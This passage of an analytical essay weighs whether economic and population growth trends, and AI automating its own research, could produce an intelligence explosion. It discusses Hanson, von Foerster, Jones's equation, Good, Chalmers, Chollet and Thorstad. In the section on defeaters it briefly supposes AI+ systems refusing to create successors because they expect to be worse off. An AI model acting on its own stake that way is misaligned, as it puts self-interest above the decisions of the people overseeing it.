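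Those three numbers are close together, but there are only three of them, and one compares brains with economies. Hanson's other estimates vary much more. A simpler version of his model, which adds four exponentials together, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. In a message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put it between one month and four years. His summary in the December 2000 version was that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

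The method does worse at predicting when the next mode will start. Hanson supposed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. In his preferred model, this put the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time he published the revision. The simpler model gave 1963, 2032 or 2066.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry was partly a forecast. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he said this was because the transition to industry was only half complete. If so, growth should have sped up in the following years, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

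Hanson's models fit the past better than a single hyperbola, though they have more adjustable parameters. Their average error was under 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. In the debate over *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant warned that forecasters can make any curve fit, even the Manhattan skyline, if they call every departure from it an error.

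Hanson suggests that the economy did not grow faster earlier because a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then starts as a small sector that already grows at the rate the whole economy will later reach. Farming populations, for example, grew exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated world output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy took about a century to double.

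A forecaster could therefore look for the next mode among today's fastest-growing sectors, and AI would be an obvious candidate. But Hanson also says that sectors growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down, because the economy's size limits them. We would expect to see rapid growth in the AI industry whether AI were the next driver or just another industry having a boom.

Hanson's pattern at least limits what could cause the next acceleration. Children take about 20 years to become workers, so an economy cannot double its human workforce in a few weeks. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. If a new growth mode with a doubling time of weeks does arrive, it will almost certainly rely on manufactured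 machines to do the work, though the case for expecting such a mode rests on only two earlier jumps in two million years.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They thought people might be an exception to biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions, until humanity acts almost as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then form a stronger coalition, so it would grow at a faster rate.

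They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was:

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Each time the remaining years halve, the population roughly doubles. In the growth equation, the exponent p is about 2.01, almost exactly what Kremer's model of people and ideas would give three decades later. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, a close fit for two thousand years of history.

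The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says it was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it partly as a warning to do something about population growth. It would be unfair to treat the authors as failed prophets, but their curve is still a good test of whether a long, close fit can support an extrapolation.

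On the forecast date, the world had about 8.3 billion people. That figure follows from Meanwhile's *Globe*, a data site that uses World Bank estimates and gives 8.22 billion for 2025, with growth of 0.9% a year. The forecast's margin of error runs until 2032, but population cannot become infinite by then with growth below 1% and falling.

The curve fit the population very well for a long time. It gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the true number was roughly 3 billion. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the curve began to fail in about 1993. The gap then grew quickly, and for the middle of 2025 the formula gives about 130 billion people, sixteen times the actual population.

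The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to comments by Cohen relayed in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The formula required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1993 and more than 70% in 2025. Actual growth around 1960 was faster than the formula required, so the population stayed close to the curve for three decades after its growth had begun to slow. A forecaster who checked only the population size would have thought the theory was holding in 1990, but could have seen the problem 20 years sooner by checking the growth rate.

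Von Foerster and his colleagues also misjudged how far they were extrapolating. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could get within ten, because they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond their last observation. But the population had doubled only about four times in all their data, and the curve doubles infinitely many times in that last 4%. Any curve with a finite-time singularity has this problem, because nearly all of its growth happens in the final years, which look like a small extension of the record.

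The trend broke because people stopped having more children as they became richer and healthier. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the earlier growth came from medicine, sanitation and food keeping more children alive, not from parents wanting bigger families. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities helped lower birth rates.

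The 1960 paper calculated that stopping the growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. It described this as extraordinarily difficult and discussed a hypothetical control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level, and no worldwide authority had to impose the change. Population is still growing, but Origo cites a United Nations projection that it will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

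Prosperity stopped leading to more people, although cooperation and the food supply had not failed. Nobody could have found this weakness by examining the curve more carefully, because finding it took knowledge of how families behave. The premise that the acceleration will continue faces the same risk, so a forecaster who extends the historical acceleration needs to know which links in the loop still hold.

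### Labour that output can buy

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) connects the acceleration to AI, crediting Christiano with most of the ideas. He argues that the Industrial Revolution produced far more machinery, but machines did not invent things, so they could not make up for the inventors lost when population growth slowed. His title gives 1960 as the year the singularity "was cancelled". He suggests that AI could revive it by allowing money to be turned into researchers again.

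Economists have a standard equation for this problem. Ord gives a version that comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and it can be rewritten as:

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 and represents the difficulty of finding new ideas once people have found the easy ones. If L stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, so technology cannot keep growing even exponentially. Jones argues that growth was steady in the past because the population grew exponentially and supplied enough new researchers to make up for the increasing difficulty.

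For that reason, if Jones is right and nothing replaces population growth, technological progress should eventually slow down after world population peaks, not just stop accelerating. Countries can still move more people into research, and many talented people around the world never get the chance to do it. But any realistic ceiling on the share of people who do research is far below 100%.

AI labour has no such ceiling, at least in principle. Ord treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems that run on it. A richer economy can buy more chips, and better technology can get more work out of each chip, so both factors can grow with output, as the human population once did.

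A simple case shows how much this could matter. Set λ and β both to 1, and suppose that AI efficiency rises in step with technology in general. Each time technology doubles, the following happens:

| Who does the research | Research labour | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | unchanged | halves |
| AI on a constant stock of chips | doubles | unchanged |
| AI on a stock of chips that doubles as well | quadruples | doubles |

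These are the cases p = 0, p = 1 and p = 2. With people alone, progress adds the same amount each year. With AI whose hardware grows with the economy, the exponent returns to the one that von Foerster and Kremer found in the population record. The example's values are illustrative, and a larger β would weaken all three cases.

AI labour also avoids the problem that defeated the 1960 forecast, which was that richer parents have tended to have fewer children. Companies buy chips when they expect them to pay for themselves, so if AI research is profitable, extra wealth should lead to more of it. Scarce electricity, slow chip factories or government restrictions could still limit supply, but a preference for smaller families would not in itself make those limits more severe.

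Some evidence suggests that the loss of population growth matters less than this argument implies. Straus's *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* reports new research by Scott and other economists, which found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This is a good reason not to expect quick economic damage from an ageing population, but it tells us less about the world's supply of ideas, because a country with few children can still use inventions from elsewhere. The number of researchers worldwide has also kept rising for reasons other than births, as more countries have educated more of their people.

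The main uncertainty is whether AI systems can replace researchers or only make them more productive. One biologist with a thousand microscopes can't do the work of a thousand biologists. If some essential part of research still needs a person, that part will limit the pace of research, and buying more chips will bring diminishing gains. General AI would restore the feedback loop for research that consists mostly of thinking, though bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could still slow technology as a whole.

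### Rival drivers

"The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, lists four ways to create greater-than-human intelligence. Developers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

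Networks have been tested the longest. Since 1993 the internet has connected billions of people and made it much easier for researchers to find one another's work. This may have made each researcher more productive, but it has not created new researchers, and growth in the leading economies has not sped up. In the equation above, a better network raises δ. A one-off rise in δ makes technology grow faster only temporarily, because new ideas become harder to find.

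Close links between people and computers have a similar limit. Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence might be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch. An interface could make each user much more capable, but every unit of labour would still need a person. The supply of labour would grow only as fast as the computer's share of the thinking, and once the computer did nearly all of it, AI would in effect be driving the acceleration.

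Biological enhancement is slower still. If parents could choose embryos with much higher intelligence starting in 2030, the first of those children would begin research careers in the 2050s, and their own children a generation later. Enhancement might produce extraordinary scientists, but a feedback loop that takes 25 years or more per generation could not produce doublings in months. Richer societies might also still have fewer children. Drugs or implants for adults would act sooner, but they would improve only people who already exist.

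The rival closest to AI is brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a particular human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of such copies. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an emulated researcher, which is the property that matters for the loop. Kurzweil thought reverse engineering the brain was the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence. He proposed slicing and scanning frozen brains, and later sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. He expected the robots to be viable by 2030.

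Brain emulation would require a great deal of biology first. Kurzweil estimates that a brain has 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, so a faithful copy would have to capture about 100 trillion connections and enough detail about how each one behaves. AI developers have instead trained neural networks on text and other data, and have built systems that can write software and help with research without copying a brain. Emulation could still arrive first if progress towards general AI stalled. In that case the acceleration might continue, but the premise that AI is its next driver would, read strictly, be false.

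The comparison favours AI because people can manufacture it, copy it quickly and buy more of it as they get richer, and because it already does some of the work. None of these reasons comes from the historical trend. Someone in 1700 with perfect records of world output could not have used them to predict the steam engine or the research laboratory. The trend is equally compatible with AI, with emulation and with no next driver at all, just as the population record in 1960 was compatible with both an explosion and the slowdown that followed.

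Those reasons would be just as strong if Hanson had miscounted the growth modes or if the ancient population figures were wrong by half. History still gives some reason to take another acceleration seriously, because growth rates have risen enormously before, and the old loop in which more output led to more inventors is a plausible part of the explanation. But the forecast depends more on the mechanism than on the fit to past growth. If AI cannot do research without people, even a close fit would not make up for it.

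## Whether general AI would build superintelligence

If AI systems can do research without people, they can do research on AI. Good expected this to produce machines far beyond human ability. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965:

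1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than any person. If it is the best machine people can build, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But the improvement could be as small as a thousandth of 1%. An explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the last, how long each round of design takes, and how many rounds there can be, all of which Good's reasoning leaves open.

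In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his work, the philosopher David Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers observes that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually hold everyone back. Good's reasoning doesn't show that AI design is different, though it may well be, since engineers can enlarge a machine but not a pupil's brain.

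### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the paper those commentaries discuss, tried to fill the gap. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. People will build AI before long.
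2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that.

Together these steps lead from today's technology to superintelligence. Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each step to allow for events such as a war or a ban on AI. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The feedback premise assumes general AI already exists, so it corresponds to the last two steps.

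Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because parents who get better at reproducing don't have cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because anyone who reached human level with it could then improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. To reject this step, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better. Either would be a strange coincidence, and Go programs did not stop improving when they reached the level of the best human players.

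Getting from AI+ to AI++ is harder, because the improvement has to happen again and again. Here Chalmers uses mathematical induction. A claim that is true of the first case, and that is true of each further case whenever it is true of the one before, is true of every case. He also needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With a gain of 10%, the induction runs as follows:

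- **First machine.** People build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are.
- **Next machine.** A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer is also 10% better at design. It can therefore build something 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could build. Its designer could build at least the machine itself, so the new machine is at least 10% more intelligent than the machine that built it.
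- **Every later machine.** The new machine is again 10% more intelligent than its designer, so the same reasoning applies to its successor.

After n rounds, the latest machine is 1.1^n times as intelligent as people. If 100 times human intelligence is enough for superintelligence, reaching it takes 49 rounds, so the proportionality thesis only has to be true of one kind of system for that many rounds.

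The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions set a minimum gain for every round, which excludes such a series. This answers the logical objection, but leaves open whether real machines would keep achieving that minimum.

Three patterns show how much depends on this. Each begins with a gain of 10%, and the figures are multiples of the starting level:

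| Gain in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.61 | 2.59 | 117 | no ceiling |
| 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ...) | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 | no ceiling, but reaches 100 only after about 60 billion billion rounds |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | ceiling at about 1.21 |

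Chalmers himself gives the halving series as an example of diminishing returns. Its percentages never add up to more than 20, so intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the start. Machines can therefore keep building better machines forever without coming close to superintelligence. In the middle row the percentages add up without limit, but so slowly that no one would notice that intelligence had no ceiling.

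### Rounds and years

The table shows the number of rounds, but the proportionality thesis doesn't determine how long each one takes. If every round takes a year, steady gains of 10% give ordinary exponential growth, and the hundredfold machine arrives after 49 years. Chalmers therefore adds that AI+ would probably run on much faster hardware than brains. In the extreme case, each generation of machines also thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, reaching a finite-time singularity after four years.

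Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to distinguish the gain per round from the time each round takes. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. Without them, each neutron would have led, on average, to fewer than one new neutron. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the gain per round would have been the same, but the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

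Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce the quantity he thinks matters, which is the return a system gets from reinvesting cognitive work in improving cognition. He doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. If the return is well below one, progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the economy. If it is far above one and each round of reinvestment is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

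### Machines that could but don't

A machine that can build a better one might not do so. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people may decide not to build AI+, governments may ban it, or AI+ systems may refuse to create successors because their designers made them reluctant or because they expect to be worse off.

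Chalmers distinguishes defeaters from obstacles such as diminishing returns, which mean the ability itself is missing. If "absent defeaters" excluded everything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivial.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he raised a possible government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they thought the United States would not try it, because a rival might then build AI+ first. The feedback premise is a forecast that the improvements will happen, and his argument alone does not establish that. Someone could accept all of his reasoning and still reject the premise because they expect governments to halt the work.

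### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The induction assumes a scale on which one machine can be 10% more intelligent than another. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had presented the argument in a talk without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines these terms, but nobody knows how to measure the difference in intelligence between a person and a mouse in units that also apply to machines.

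A change of scale can even reverse the result. If someone rescores the machines that improve by 10% a round, using the logarithm of their old score, each round adds the same number of points. The percentage gains then shrink, so the proportionality thesis is false of the same machines. Chalmers concedes this and asks for a scale that fits our ordinary sense of intelligence.

His better reply drops the concept of intelligence. The argument needs only some ability, G, such as programming, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build systems with more G than they have themselves, and an increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. If large enough increases in G also bring increases in some other ability that people care about, H, then H will grow too. G and H can be quite narrow, so rejecting the idea of general intelligence doesn't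 refute the argument.

They have made superintelligence harder to reach, though, because it takes far more than skill at programming. An AI system might become a superb AI researcher and remain a mediocre biologist. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly such abilities are correlated, but points out that the system wouldn't have to be good at biology itself if it could build another system that was.

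The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises a different problem of measurement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites evidence from chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

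Thorstad's transistor figures are a good answer to anyone who measures intelligence by computing power. The game results are weaker evidence, because the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. For the feedback premise, the obvious candidate is how much more AI research gets done with a better system.

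### Culture and environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argued that general intelligence cannot exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist, dismissed the theorem as trivial and useless for this purpose. Yudkowsky explains why with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The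 rule can't beat chance on a fair coin, but it can learn any bias from experience. A person can also learn patterns that the rule misses, such as one head followed by two tails over and over. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world that has patterns, as ours does, so the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. But all humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, so we can't learn much from the differences between them about what a different design could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but humans, who are also primates, can. Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself, something no person could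 have done alone.

Chollet's best argument is that most human ability lies outside the individual brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. Developing AI took a civilization rather than any single person, so he saw no reason why a single AI system should be able to build one more intelligent than itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that can come from technology. People can do far more than they once could, even though human intelligence has changed little.

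Chalmers replies that engineers could give an AI system a body and a culture if it needs them. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel note in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that people could copy a fully trained AI expert as often as the hardware allowed, producing a community of experts at once. Yudkowsky adds that human groups combine their abilities badly. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters.

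These replies show that Chollet did not prove an explosion impossible. General AI would start with everything that people have written down, and it could work as a large group. But AlphaGo Zero learned so fast partly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play as many games as needed. An AI system has to try a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes computers and time. Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, but it doesn't follow that a little is enough.

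In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. He argues that it usually doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, which builds on its own results, but he says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

Yudkowsky answers that the world economy builds on its own output and has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's general rule that such systems don't. But in the MIRI reply he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, though he offers little evidence for this. AI researchers might avoid the slowdown if he is right about the cause, but they would face it too if discoveries have simply become harder.

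### Evidence that better minds are better designers

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their ability to design things was relatively small, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. A 10% increase in ability might therefore produce a next generation that is more than 10% better.

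Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are sound. If we measure Turing's ability by his achievement, the difference between him and an average person wasn't small.

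Yudkowsky draws his evidence from millions of years of human evolution. He argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It should have slowed dramatically if each step up in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument from brain size. A larger brain has disadvantages, so natural selection favours one only while the benefits of the extra brain tissue outweigh them. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for several million years. He concludes that additional brain tissue became more valuable over that time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. People have also never been able to use the gains from their inventions to give themselves bigger or faster brains, while an AI system could do the equivalent.

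This is better evidence than the Turing example, but it isn't decisive. Brains could also have grown because it became easier to supply them with energy. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, which may not track the ability to design minds, and the obstacles to evolving intelligence may differ from the obstacles to engineering it. The evolutionary record also ends at the human level, whereas the feedback premise is about what happens above it. The record does make it unlikely that intelligence hits steeply diminishing returns well below our level. It would be a little surprising if they began exactly at our level, but they could begin not far above it.

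### Bottlenecks and harder problems

Loosemore and Goertzel say the explosion would start when an AI system could understand and improve its own design. A system that could only run a household wouldn't be enough. They argue that a self-improving system could reach 100 to 1,000 times the human level by answering futurist Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. Investment would be plentiful, they say, because companies and governments would compete to build the system. If its software proved too complex to improve, it could run on faster hardware. Because signals in the brain are so slow, silicon could do the same kind of thinking a thousand times faster before communication delays mattered.

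The reply about speed works best for an AI system that imitates the brain at the brain's own pace. Present AI systems already run on silicon, so they cannot gain speed by replacing neurons with chips. Faster hardware would require better chips or more of them, and engineers need factories to make either.

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that it would be a coincidence if laboratories, which are short of good scientists, had already reached the fastest possible speed of experiment, and that more scientists would surely find quicker methods. This is plausible, and it suggests that research could speed up somewhat. But a limit at five times today's speed would require no coincidence, and it would still rule out a thousandfold acceleration in work that depends on experiments.

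Thorstad illustrates such limits with a process in which nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process runs only ten times faster. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and suggests that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. He accepts that bottlenecks would absorb most of the gain, but still expects a huge effect. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress years of progress into months, though it might not be enough to reach superintelligence quickly.

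The most serious objection is that improvements may get harder faster than the designers get better. Thorstad points to industries where progress has quickly become harder. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers can't escape this difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of improvement.

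But the gains in the designers' ability also add up. Moore's law continued despite falling research productivity because the industry spent far more on research, and an AI system that improved itself would also increase the amount of research. Suppose machines do all the work, each generation works 10% faster than the last, and the first round takes a year. If each further 10% improvement needs 5% more work than the last, the rounds get shorter. The machines reach 100 times their starting speed in about 20 years, and all later rounds together would take little more than two years. If each improvement needs 15% more work, the rounds get longer, and the same hundredfold gain takes about 170 years.

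Thorstad also says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is fair when the claim is that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in 18 months, as in a model he cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But Chalmers allows decades, and by Thorstad's own arithmetic, doubling every two years gives a thousandfold increase in 20 years. Computer chips kept up roughly that pace for much longer. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with both an intelligence explosion and progress that peters out. To tell which is more likely, researchers have to measure how quickly AI improvements get harder and compare that with how much each improvement adds to the research.

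## How strong the feedback must be

Economists who model an intelligence explosion usually apply Jones's 1995 equation for technology to AI itself. Written for the rate of change of A instead of its growth rate, as Ord has it, the equation is:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. L is still research labour, and δ is still the productivity of each researcher.

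The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 24% for the same number of researchers, and if β is 0.8, by 43%. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero.

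Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research as well as people would. The number of them that a company can run is its compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = C × A. Jones's equation becomes:

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

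The step L = C × A depends on what A measures. Chan and colleagues explain in their supplement that it holds exactly if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. But existing estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently developers can train a system. More efficient training allows a more capable model, not more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the workforce, and they admit that this is questionable.

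### What r leaves open

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. In this model the growth rate, g, changes at the rate (λ − β) × g², so the speed depends on the difference between the two exponents. Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The growth rate is then ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. With λ at 0.6, two values of β give very different futures:

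| Years after full automation | Growth rate if β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | Growth rate if β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.53 |

The figures are multiples of the starting rate. With the lower β, growth is ten times as fast after 0.9 / (0.2 × ln 3), or about 4.1 years. With the higher β, growth is half as fast after 1 / (0.2 × ln 3), or about 4.5 years.

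Chan and colleagues reach a tenfold acceleration in about 1.5 years, even though their r of about 1.39 is slightly lower than in the example. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference between λ and β is therefore 0.39 instead of 0.2, so growth becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings of efficiency, compared with 16.6 in the example. Their first doubling also takes 4.5 months instead of about seven.

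A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues got their exponents by averaging estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6. An estimate of the timing could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if r were known exactly.

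Research could also speed up a great deal with r below 1, because automation might suddenly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. With λ at 0.6, Jones's equation implies that a workforce 1,000 times larger would immediately make progress 63 times faster, whatever happened afterwards.

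That number deserves little trust. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, which implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it may fail badly when the number grows a thousandfold.

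Compute could also keep growing. If r is 0.75 and the compute for AI researchers triples every year, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r/(1 − r) times that of compute instead of fading. Here that is three times, so efficiency triples every four months. r must exceed 1 only for software alone to sustain acceleration. If r is below 1, progress can still become much faster, but only with a continuing supply of new chips.

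### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. If research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of A). Then r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, provides the best-known evidence on rising difficulty. It found that ideas were getting harder to find in one industry after another. Thorstad uses one of its findings, an 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity, against the singularity hypothesis. But the same figure implies an r of about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times under Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times.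 In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster, which implies an r well below 1.

Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, not that r is below 1. The semiconductor figure does not apply directly to AI. As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. The value of r for labour alone would be lower.

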